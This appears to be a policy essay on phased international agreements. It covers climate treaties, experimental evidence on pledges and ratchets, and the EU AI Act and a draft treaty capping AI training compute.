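These models probably make late cuts look too fragile because they treat a cut as a yearly expense that a government can stop at any time. But a factory that has already replaced its machines has little reason to change back, and the companies that sell clean equipment will lobby to keep the rules.

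### Climate clubs

A penalty on outsiders that grows as more countries join could keep members from leaving when their delayed commitments take effect. Members of Nordhaus's proposed club would charge a tariff on imports from all other countries, so outsiders would lose more trade as each new member joined.

Suppose each member imposes a loss of 0.5 a year on each outsider. With four members, an outsider loses 2, enough to bring in a fifth country if it gets a ten-year delay. The fifth country starts applying the penalty when it joins, so the remaining outsiders lose 2.5. That brings in a sixth country on the same terms. Outsiders now lose 3, more than the 2.5 they would lose by cutting at once, so the remaining four join without a delay. When the first delays end, a country that left would save 2.5 but lose 4.5 to penalties from the nine others, so it stays.

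In this example, the delay helps the club grow large enough that it no longer needs delays. India's decision to join the ozone treaty as its export market shrank looks much like this.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, explains why a targeted penalty matters. Under Kyoto and Paris, members can respond to a cheater only by cutting their own emissions less, which harms everyone, whereas a club can withhold a benefit from the cheater alone. The paper finds no detectable effect of Kyoto or Paris on members' emissions but a sharp fall in HFC emissions among members of the Kigali Amendment. This supports clubs less strongly than it appears to, because Kigali's ban on trade with non-members starts only in 2033 and developing countries had no HFC limits before 2024.

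The club example assumes that members are willing to impose the penalty and that outsiders cannot retaliate. Barrett warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked agreements for different gases. During the 2025 shipping talks, the United States, an outsider, threatened to penalize countries that supported the new rules. A club that excludes the largest economies may face more pressure than it can apply.

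### Why expected renegotiation weakens investment

Short commitments avoid promises that governments will not keep, but they can discourage investment. Suppose a country can spend 10 on wind farms that will save it 15 in meeting its emission limits. If it builds them, it expects other countries to press it for a tighter limit at new talks in five years, because it will then be able to cut emissions cheaply. If the tighter limit takes away 8 of the saving, the country keeps only 7, which is less than the wind farms cost, so it does not build them. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

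In Harstad's model, countries can invest less in clean energy before talks than they would if they expected no agreement. Each country fears that investing will bring it a tighter limit, and it also has less need for its own clean energy because it expects the talks to reduce emissions anyway. A series of short agreements can therefore leave every country worse off than no agreement at all. This is more likely when clean technology is expensive and long-lasting.

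Longer commitments give a country more incentive to invest, because it keeps the savings for more years. But nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now, so the best length for a commitment depends on how uncertain the future is. As an agreement nears its end, its limits should become stricter to make up for the weaker incentive to invest.

Another remedy is to let old limits stay in force until countries agree on new ones. In an article from the University of Oslo, Harstad points out that trade agreements work this way. Under this rule, a country that has invested can meet its existing limit cheaply even if the talks fail, which strengthens its bargaining position.

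The ozone treaty follows this approach, since its cuts are permanent and members can vote to tighten them. Kyoto's targets, by contrast, expired. Frankel's century-long formula would create a hold-up problem, because building clean power plants would lower a country's next limit. Paris pledges are also renewed every five years, but other countries cannot impose a tighter one, which should make hold-up less of a concern.

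Solar and wind power spread rapidly under these short, weak agreements. Companies make most of the investments in them, and they respond to prices, subsidies and competitors as well as to the next round of climate talks. The hold-up problem probably matters more for projects that depend on a government's long-term plans, such as nuclear plants or national power grids.

### Treaty length and membership

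The hold-up problem may have the useful side effect of encouraging countries to join an agreement. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) models countries that first decide whether to join, after which the members choose how long the agreement will last. If every expected member joins, they sign a long agreement and invest heavily. If one stays out, the members may prefer a short agreement so that the missing country can join the next round.

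If members sign only a short agreement when a country stays out, investment is lower and emissions are higher, which also harms that country. It therefore loses more by free riding than it would under a treaty of fixed length, and the stable group can be much larger than three or four countries. This works only if each missing country matters enough for the members to wait for it. In a very large group, they would sign the long agreement without it.

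Eichner and Kollenbach found that the result also depends on how quickly countries can build clean technology. If a cheap technology can be built quickly, as is increasingly true of solar panels, countries can invest after the talks, and the hold-up problem no longer discourages free riding.

Kyoto offers little support for this theory. Its first commitment period was short and the United States stayed out, but governments had chosen that length in 1997, before the United States rejected the treaty. The prospect of another short period did not bring the United States back.

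### Small steps to build trust

Gradual steps can help countries cooperate when they do not trust each other. Suppose two countries each have ten units to cut, and each unit costs the country that cuts it 1.5 and gives each country a benefit of 1. If both finish, each gains 5. A country that cuts everything at once while the other does nothing loses 5. If they cut one unit at a time and stop as soon as either fails to match the other, the most a country can lose is 0.5.

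Phased cuts fail, however, if the countries know which step is last. A country that skips a step saves 0.5 per unit and gives up a future gain of 0.5 for each unit still to come. At the last step it has nothing more to lose, so it does not cut. The other country expects this and has no reason to take the step before, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier step. To prevent this, each step can be at most half of what is left, even if the countries do not discount the future. They then keep approaching the goal but never fully reach it.

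By this reasoning, the largest steps in a schedule should come early. The CFC schedule for developing countries roughly followed this pattern, with successive cuts of 50, 35 and 15 percentage points of the baseline. But the HFC schedule for India's group leaves 55 points for the last step, in 2047. The Chemical Weapons Convention also left 55 percent of the stock for its last stage, though the temptation to cheat that the model assumes hardly applied there.

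Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, modelled countries that can reopen talks but cannot make long-term promises or punish one another. In their model, patient countries can reach an effective agreement after a series of weak, short-lived ones, provided they believe success is possible but difficult. The path from Kyoto through Copenhagen to Paris could be leading to an effective agreement or could simply be a series of failures, and the model offers no easy way to tell which before an effective agreement is reached.

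A modest start can also attract more members. In Harstad's model of pledges, the size of the group depends on how much weight members give to one another's interests when they set their cuts. At most three countries join if members give those interests full weight, but up to nine can join if they give them a quarter of that weight. Each of the nine cuts as much as each of the three would have, because every cut benefits more members, so the total cut is three times as large.

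This is a good argument for the Paris approach, but it depends on countries cutting more as others join, and the Paris pledges for the next decade add little to current policies.

### Starting with a few committed members

Negotiators can also admit countries in stages. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that starting with a few countries and expanding can make strategic sense, because the order in which members join affects how much they eventually cooperate.

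Suppose three countries want a 40 percent cut, seven want 10 percent, and every member must agree to the terms. If all ten negotiate together, they will settle on 10 percent, but the three can start alone and set 40 percent. Countries that join later must accept that target because changing it requires the founders' consent.

*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small group of countries can grow large over time. The ozone treaty's membership grew this way, and later members accepted the existing schedule. The EU has expanded similarly, requiring new members to adopt its rules.

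Kyoto also started with a committed group, but no large developing country followed it into binding targets. Newcomers had less reason to join Kyoto than the EU or the ozone treaty. EU members get access to a large market, and the ozone treaty offered trade and aid, but a country outside Kyoto benefited from its members' emissions cuts without joining.

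## What experiments, surveys and treaty statistics show

Economists' models of free riding usually assume that each player works out its own advantage and expects the others to do the same. If keeping money always pays better than giving it to the group, such players give nothing. In laboratory games, people typically give about half of what they could in the first round and less in later rounds. Many are conditional cooperators, who give as long as they see others giving. A phased schedule could help them by showing what the others will do before they have to give much themselves. It could also make them cautious if it locks in whatever they give first.

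### When today's effort sets tomorrow's minimum

Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new pledge should go further than its last. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested rules of this kind on 340 people at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of four. In each of five periods, every member received 100 units of play money and chose how much to give to a fund that benefited the whole group. A selfish player would give 15 units, while the group did best if everyone gave 90. In some groups members chose freely, in others they could not give less than in the previous period, and in others they had to give more every time.

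Gallier and Sturm measured cooperation on a scale from 0 percent, for giving 15 units, to 100 percent, for giving 90. It averaged 40 percent in the free groups, 22 percent under the rule against decreases and 20 percent under the rule requiring increases. The loss came at the start, when cooperation was 49 percent in the free groups and 10 or 11 percent under either rule.

This is the ratchet effect, in which people give less now if the amount they give sets a minimum for later. The idea comes from research on centrally planned economies, where managers who beat a target could expect a higher one next time. Baseline inflation under the ozone treaty has a similar cause. Gallier and Sturm also cite Japan, which required future televisions to be as efficient as the best model sold in a base year. Manufacturers responded by holding back the efficiency of their products.

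Fear of exploitation explains the results better than pure selfishness. The rule against decreases would not have changed the behavior of a purely selfish player, since giving 15 units every time satisfies it. Under the two ratchet rules, people who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated 7 to 9 points less in the next. In the free groups, the difference was under 1 point.

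In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) ran a simpler online game with 368 students recruited in Cologne. In this game, a selfish player gives nothing, and the group does best if everyone gives everything. About half the groups made one decision per round. The others made five, and at each one members could add to what they had already given in that round but could not take anything back. For Magdeburg, the table shows cooperation on the 0 to 100 scale, and for Cologne, it shows the share of money given.

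| Experiment and rule | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, free choice | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| Magdeburg, no decreases | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| Cologne, one decision, free choice | 46% | 11% | 32% |
| Cologne, one decision, no decreases | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Cologne, five decisions, free choice | 68% | 52% | 60% |
| Cologne, five decisions, no decreases | 47% | 68% | 58% |

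In the Cologne experiment, the ratchet did not significantly change the average contribution. In all three comparisons it lowered contributions at the start and left them somewhat higher at the end, so it might raise the average in a longer game. But five rounds of Paris pledges take 25 years, and a weak start adds to warming because warming depends on total emissions.

Countries can also avoid the Paris ratchet more easily than students could avoid the one in the laboratory. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) notes that by 2021 more than half of the updated pledges did not meet the requirement to go further than the previous ones. Because countries can ignore this requirement, they have less reason to make low first pledges, but also less reason to raise them later.

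Splitting each round into five decisions nearly doubled giving, with or without the ratchet. Gallier and colleagues take this as support for updating climate pledges more often. I think it is better evidence for small, irreversible steps, because each decision moved money that the giver could not take back, whereas a government can file a new pledge every year without cutting emissions. The result also goes against the theoretical argument that stepwise cooperation unravels from the last step backwards. The game had a fixed end, yet people making five decisions a round without the ratchet still gave 52 percent in the last round.

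Small steps may build trust only if they require some sacrifice. *An experimental investigation of the effectiveness of pledge-and-review* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups cooperate better on a hard task after starting with an easier one, in which contributors keep more of the benefit of what they give. The easier start did not build greater trust or improve cooperation. One possible reason is that people who get back nearly all they contribute reveal little about their willingness to contribute at a larger loss. A schedule that begins with limits equal to business as usual may also reveal little about whether the parties would accept stricter ones.

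### Pledges, grades and contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, designed a game closer to the Paris Agreement, with 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a simulated catastrophe cost each member €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily and reached zero at 100.

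Each group chose a target, its members made pledges, and then they contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, members also graded one another, after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end.

The reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Grading at the end worked best, with contributions 19 percent higher than without a review and the average risk of catastrophe down from 84 to 62 percent. But with about ten groups in each version, the experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

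High pledges earned good grades only before anyone had contributed. When students graded one another at the end, they looked mainly at contributions, and a larger pledge led to a worse grade because people often failed to keep it. A low pledge was a more reliable signal than a high one, because nearly everyone who pledged little gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. One or two free riders were usually enough to spoil a group's result, since other members responded by giving less in the second stage.

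Other experiments on pledge and review have had conflicting results. In a laboratory version of Harstad's bargaining model, pledge and review made groups more efficient in every setting, possibly because people could test one another's willingness to cooperate without risk. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*.

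### One commitment for all or one for each

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested differentiated commitments more directly in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, with 500 participants in Munich. In the main versions of the experiment, the four members of a group had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a common project. They could join a three-minute negotiation or stay out.

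The negotiations took three forms. With individual commitments, each member decided only on their own investment, as under the Paris Agreement. With tailored commitments, the members had to agree unanimously on a list of amounts, one for each member. With a uniform commitment, each member proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined. The table gives investment as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group. The figures for joining and agreement come from the versions in which the computer enforced commitments.

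| Commitment | Joined the talks | Talks reaching agreement | Investment if enforced | Investment if not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83% | No agreement needed | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored | 88% | 43% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform | 82% | All | 83% | 52% |

The uniform rule works because raising a proposal is safe. If Anna proposes 60 and Ben proposes 40, both must invest at least 40. If Ben then raises his proposal to 60, both must invest at least 60, so he never has to invest more than she does.

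Tailored commitments did badly because members could not agree on them, not because the terms were unequal. When groups agreed on tailored commitments, these reached 87 percent of the best level, compared with 89 percent for people who joined talks on a uniform minimum. When all four members were identical, making equal shares the obvious deal, tailored and uniform talks led to almost the same investment (58 and 57 percent).

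Negotiators can therefore differentiate commitments at less risk if they bargain over a single number or rule. The ozone treaty, for example, gave a whole class of countries the same ten-year delay. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that countries could pay into a climate fund in proportion to national income or past emissions, so that one rule would set unequal payments. But governments may argue as long about the rule as about the amounts. They have long disputed, for instance, how much past emissions should count.

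The lowest-proposal rule would also work poorly among nearly 200 countries, because a single reluctant member could set the minimum at zero, so Schmidt and Ockenfels would start with a club of large economies. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) simulated climate talks with Model United Nations associations, whose members practise diplomacy, and also found support for negotiating a uniform commitment.

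Alt and colleagues added a common minimum to the Magdeburg ratchet game. Their data cover 464 people, including 228 from Gallier and Sturm's experiment. Members proposed a minimum before the first period, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone. When the minimum was binding, cooperation averaged 49 percent, about twice the 25 percent under the ratchet alone.

A minimum that members were free to ignore made no significant difference overall, although only 18 groups played that version. In the first of five games, it seemed to work at least as well as the binding minimum, with 49 percent cooperation against 42 percent. By the fifth game, cooperation had fallen to about 30 percent under the voluntary minimum and risen to 55 percent under the binding one. People gave less after seeing others ignore the minimum, so the first round of a voluntary scheme may not predict later rounds well.

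Minimum contributions can also lead generous people to give less. *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* reports an experiment in which participants spent money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had spent more than the minimum before it was imposed spent less afterwards.

### Whether voters prefer delay

In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) surveyed 8,500 people in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. They randomly varied the features of hypothetical agreements to estimate how much each feature changed support.

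Cost mattered most to people, but they also preferred agreements that included more countries, divided the costs according to a familiar principle of fairness, and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. Principles such as ability to pay or responsibility for emissions divide the costs unequally, so voters in rich countries do not seem to insist on equal terms. But they also want other countries to take part, which makes a full exemption like Kyoto's harder to defend than a lighter obligation.

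In April 2019, *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* tested how other countries' participation affects support for a domestic carbon tax, with about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Britain. Support was higher when other countries adopted the tax too. These voters behave somewhat like the conditional cooperators in laboratory games.

Most phased agreements start with low costs and raise them later, on the assumption that this makes the agreements easier to accept. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2020) tested this assumption in *Constant carbon pricing increases support for climate action compared to ramping up costs over time*. They compared cost schedules with the same average cost, in the same four countries as the 2013 survey. To illustrate, a household might pay €40 a month throughout, or start at €10 and rise steadily to €70. Majorities in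 all four countries supported constant costs, and rising costs received little support.

This finding is a serious problem for the argument that governments must delay costs to satisfy voters, but it does not show that voters would reject a grace period. The survey held average costs equal, whereas a grace period usually lowers a country's total cost as well as postponing it. Governments may also want delay for reasons that voters do not share, such as the next election or pressure from an industry that needs time to replace its equipment. And people comparing two schedules in a survey can see the later costs clearly, whereas a politician in an election campaign can talk about the early costs and leave out the later ones.

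### Selection in treaty statistics

Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with specific obligations tend to have fewer ratifications, while those that provide assistance tend to have more. These findings are harder to interpret than experimental results because governments choose which treaties to write and join, whereas experimenters can assign rules to groups at random.

Ratification data probably understate the trade-off between a treaty's depth and participation in it, because diplomats rarely finish a treaty that they expect few countries to join. Suppose they could write ten demanding treaties, of which eight would attract 20 members each and two would attract 150 each, for an average of 46. If they abandon the eight, researchers see only the two with 150 members, and demanding terms appear to reduce participation only slightly.

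Selection could distort the estimated effect of assistance in either direction. Assistance will look less effective than it is if negotiators offer money mainly where poor countries would otherwise refuse to join, and more effective than it is if donors prefer to fund treaties that are already popular.

Selection also affects studies of emissions, because countries that accept targets differ from those that do not. In *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a first comparison suggests that Kyoto lowered emissions in 34 countries with targets by 25 percent of their 1990 level. The estimated effect is close to zero after an adjustment for income and democracy, because rich democracies were much more likely than other countries to accept targets.

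The margin of error around that zero runs from a reduction of about 16 percent of 1990 emissions to an increase of about 18 percent, so it includes the 7 percent reduction that Maamoun found.

The Paris Agreement is harder to study because nearly every country made a pledge. The paper compares 40 countries that promised absolute cuts covering most greenhouse gases with countries whose pledges were looser, using data up to 2022. It finds no detectable difference in emissions, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 8 percent of 1990 emissions to an increase of about 5 percent. The comparison measures only the effect of making a stricter pledge, so it would show no effect if the agreement had led both groups to cut emissions equally.

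The same method gives an estimate that the Kigali Amendment reduced developed countries' yearly HFC emissions by about 12 percent of their 1990 level. Part of this estimated reduction may have other causes. The EU had been reducing its supply of HFCs under its own law since 2015. The comparison group also included developing countries that could raise their baselines by using more HFCs in 2020 to 2022, the last three years of the study. If they did, the amendment raised emissions in the comparison group, and the estimate overstates the reduction in developed countries.

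### Promises that fall due under another government

Laboratory games and treaty statistics both cast doubt on voluntary pledges, which is significant because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students pledged more when there was a review process but did not clearly give more. Countries with stricter Paris pledges have not detectably cut emissions faster than others.

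The evidence on enforcement is less consistent. Enforcement raised investment under Schmidt and Ockenfels's uniform minimum from 52 to 83 percent, and voters in the 2013 survey liked small sanctions. Yet Bernauer and colleagues found that enforcement provisions made no significant difference to ratification, and governments usually leave serious penalties out of climate treaties. One explanation is that enforcement in the laboratory cost participants nothing and was certain, because the computer held them to their commitments and nobody could withdraw after making one. Governments have to punish one another, which does some harm to themselves, and a country that expects a penalty can leave, as Canada did.

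None of these studies measures whether a government will keep a promise that an earlier government made twenty years before. In the laboratory, the person who makes a promise also pays for it, usually within an hour or two. Survey respondents judge future costs at one point in time, and the statistics on the Paris Agreement cover only seven years. A closer test would reward one group of players for signing an agreement and leave a second group to either pay for it or withdraw.

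The closest evidence so far comes from a few real deadlines. For example, most developing countries met theirs for phasing out CFCs, but in Canada a later government abandoned the country's Kyoto target.

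## Fixed limits on AI training: the EU's staged rules and a draft treaty

Lawmakers have set few deadlines for AI so far and have already postponed some of them. The European Union's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have been phased in since then, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes. Some of the Act's rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Proposals for a treaty would use the same measure to ban large training runs.

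### Training compute as a threshold

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at half that speed, would complete 10^25 operations in about 23 days. More compute tends to make a model more capable, though algorithms and data matter too. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, because developers must plan a large training run and reserve the chips in advance. The Act's preamble makes this point (*Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

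Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The rule allows companies to train models above this threshold, but they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, assess and reduce the models' risks, and report serious incidents.

The Act also allows for errors in the threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the same class, and it must update the threshold when better algorithms or chips make it outdated. The preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, calls the number "an initial threshold".

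### The EU's dates and postponements

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
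| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Developers of general-purpose models had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine them. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. Developers got a two-year grace period for models already on the market, but companies replace models so quickly that many of these may be out of use before it ends.

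The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, so that the necessary standards and support would be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for stand-alone systems had been due to apply six days later.

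Those sixteen extra months also exempt more systems. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, a high-risk system sold before the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the rules for that version. This resembles baseline inflation, because companies gain by acting before the cutoff date.

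The delay did not satisfy critics of the rules themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU postponed them without fixing them. DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the law does not suspend the Act. The rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold, stayed in place. They affect far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, which may have made them easier to keep on schedule.

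The AI Act is regional law and offers little evidence about how a treaty between rivals would work. EU institutions can fine companies, and courts can enforce the fines. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but it doesn't limit what they train for use elsewhere. No government had to give up a military or economic lead on the promise that a competitor would do the same.

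### A draft treaty with a ban above 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last decades. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that building one anywhere could lead to human extinction.

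Others had proposed compute treaties before. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty based on a global cap on training compute. In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional version, in which developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits, and safety institutes could pause their work.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
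| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

The MIRI draft would ban training runs starting at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP, falls below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but training it would be illegal under the draft. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, which allow developers to train more capable models with the same compute.

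To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are, so the draft requires countries to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and to keep it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could break the reporting rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would be much harder.

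The main text gives countries 120 days to register all their clusters. An appendix sets out a slower schedule that begins with the largest.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first have broken the cap. Large clusters are also the easiest to find, because they use as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staged deadlines give governments more time to hide chips.

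The draft would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Governments would verify compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

### Equal limits and unequal power

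The draft treaty would set the same cap on training for every country, with no grace period for poorer countries and no fund like the ozone treaty's. It would, however, give some countries more control over the rules than others. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and each council member could veto changes to the thresholds. The council could also amend the treaty for everyone, while other treaty members could only make recommendations. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, tightening the schedule requires the support of a majority of developing countries.

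This power extends to individual projects. If a Brazilian laboratory wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing, on site.

The equal cap would also affect countries differently. Companies could keep running the large models they had already trained, but nobody could train a new one of that size. Countries without such models would have to rent access or use openly released ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date had a similar effect, except that states without nuclear weapons could not rent access to them.

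The consensus rule weakens the draft treaty's checks on the two leading powers, the United States and China. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. A formal finding that either had broken the treaty would apparently need that country's consent too. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring of declared sites and with each country's own intelligence services.

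Outsiders would face much harsher terms than a tariff. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. If an outsider seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered chips, and it would still face the threat of force. Scher and colleagues say these exit terms go beyond any precedent they could readily find. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are hard to imagine against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

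Scher and colleagues consider wide participation essential because a partial halt would soon fail. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too long, since Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

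### Six stages without dates

Appendix C of the draft describes how governments might get from today's situation to the full treaty and beyond it.

| Stage | Main steps | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | US–China declaration on responsible AI, a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, early tracking of chips | None |
| 2 | Secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on high-consequence systems, advance notice of major training runs | None |
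| 3 | Negotiation of the cap and other limits, tests of methods for checking how chips are used | None |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe and on risks such as unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | Continues, with adjustments |
| 6 | Safe development of superintelligence | Not specified |

No date or formal trigger moves governments from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues present the sequence in the appendix as a hypothetical scenario and explicitly decline to recommend it. Elsewhere, they tie the stronger steps to rising political will. Stage 4 also depends on finishing the negotiations, and stage 6 on solving the problems listed in stage 5. A government could stop at stage 2 without breaking any promise, so the sequence is not a phased commitment in the way the ozone schedule is.

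The first three stages let governments practise sharing information but do not limit training; the whole restriction then takes effect at once. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also began with a small step, but they had already agreed to the dates for the later steps. The experiment by Cherry and colleagues also suggests that easy first steps do little to build trust. Advance notice of training runs may build more trust if it reveals information that a government would rather keep secret.

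A slow build-up also conflicts with the draft's case for urgency. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the further chips will spread and the more likely secret state facilities are to appear. They defend the stages by arguing that arms control has usually developed this way and that governments can take the early steps now, before they are willing to accept a cap.

### How a limit would end

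Under the MIRI draft, the cap would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but possible signs include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single global AI project under international monitoring.

Finke focuses on this gap in a July 2026 workshop paper. He or she looked for precedents for relaxation conditions, which raise or remove a limit on AI development once they are met, in nuclear, naval and biological arms treaties, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of these agreements defines a success that would bring it to an end. They mainly set out how a country may leave when the goal has not been met. The START treaty of 1991, for instance, ran for 15 years and let either side leave on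 six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Most of these treaties did not need a test of success because their members did not want to resume the banned activity, but governments that paused AI development would expect large benefits from resuming it.

Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition. It should track the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. All sides should be able to tell whether it has been met. It should leave governments enough control over their own affairs that they don't cheat. It should also have worked in earlier treaties. The table gives Finke's ratings for five of the options.

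| Condition | Tracks risk | Easy to verify | Protects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

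Only the last option rates highly on tracking risk, the criterion Finke weighs most, but nobody has defined that option precisely enough to use. One possible test is resistance to misuse. In a trial that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the treaty had required only that a system pass the first trial, governments would have lifted the limit too early.

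If lifting the limit depended on a low number of incidents, a group that wanted to keep it could cause incidents deliberately. A low number under the limit would also be weak evidence that the larger models allowed afterward would be safe.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer two years before they agreed on limits. For AI, the limits would come first, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

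A member could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up. But the short notice would also give other members little warning that a rival was leaving, especially since Finke, unlike Scher and colleagues, does not require a departing member to give up its chips.

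The two proposals also differ in what happens if governments disagree. The MIRI draft keeps its cap unless the United States and China both want to change it, whereas Finke's five-year limit ends unless governments agree to extend it. A government that wanted to resume development could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait. Companies that expected this could spend the five years preparing for a rush, a danger Finke recognises in any fixed time limit. A government unsure about the risk would probably sign Finke's version more readily, since it would be giving up less.

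### Objections to a fixed cap

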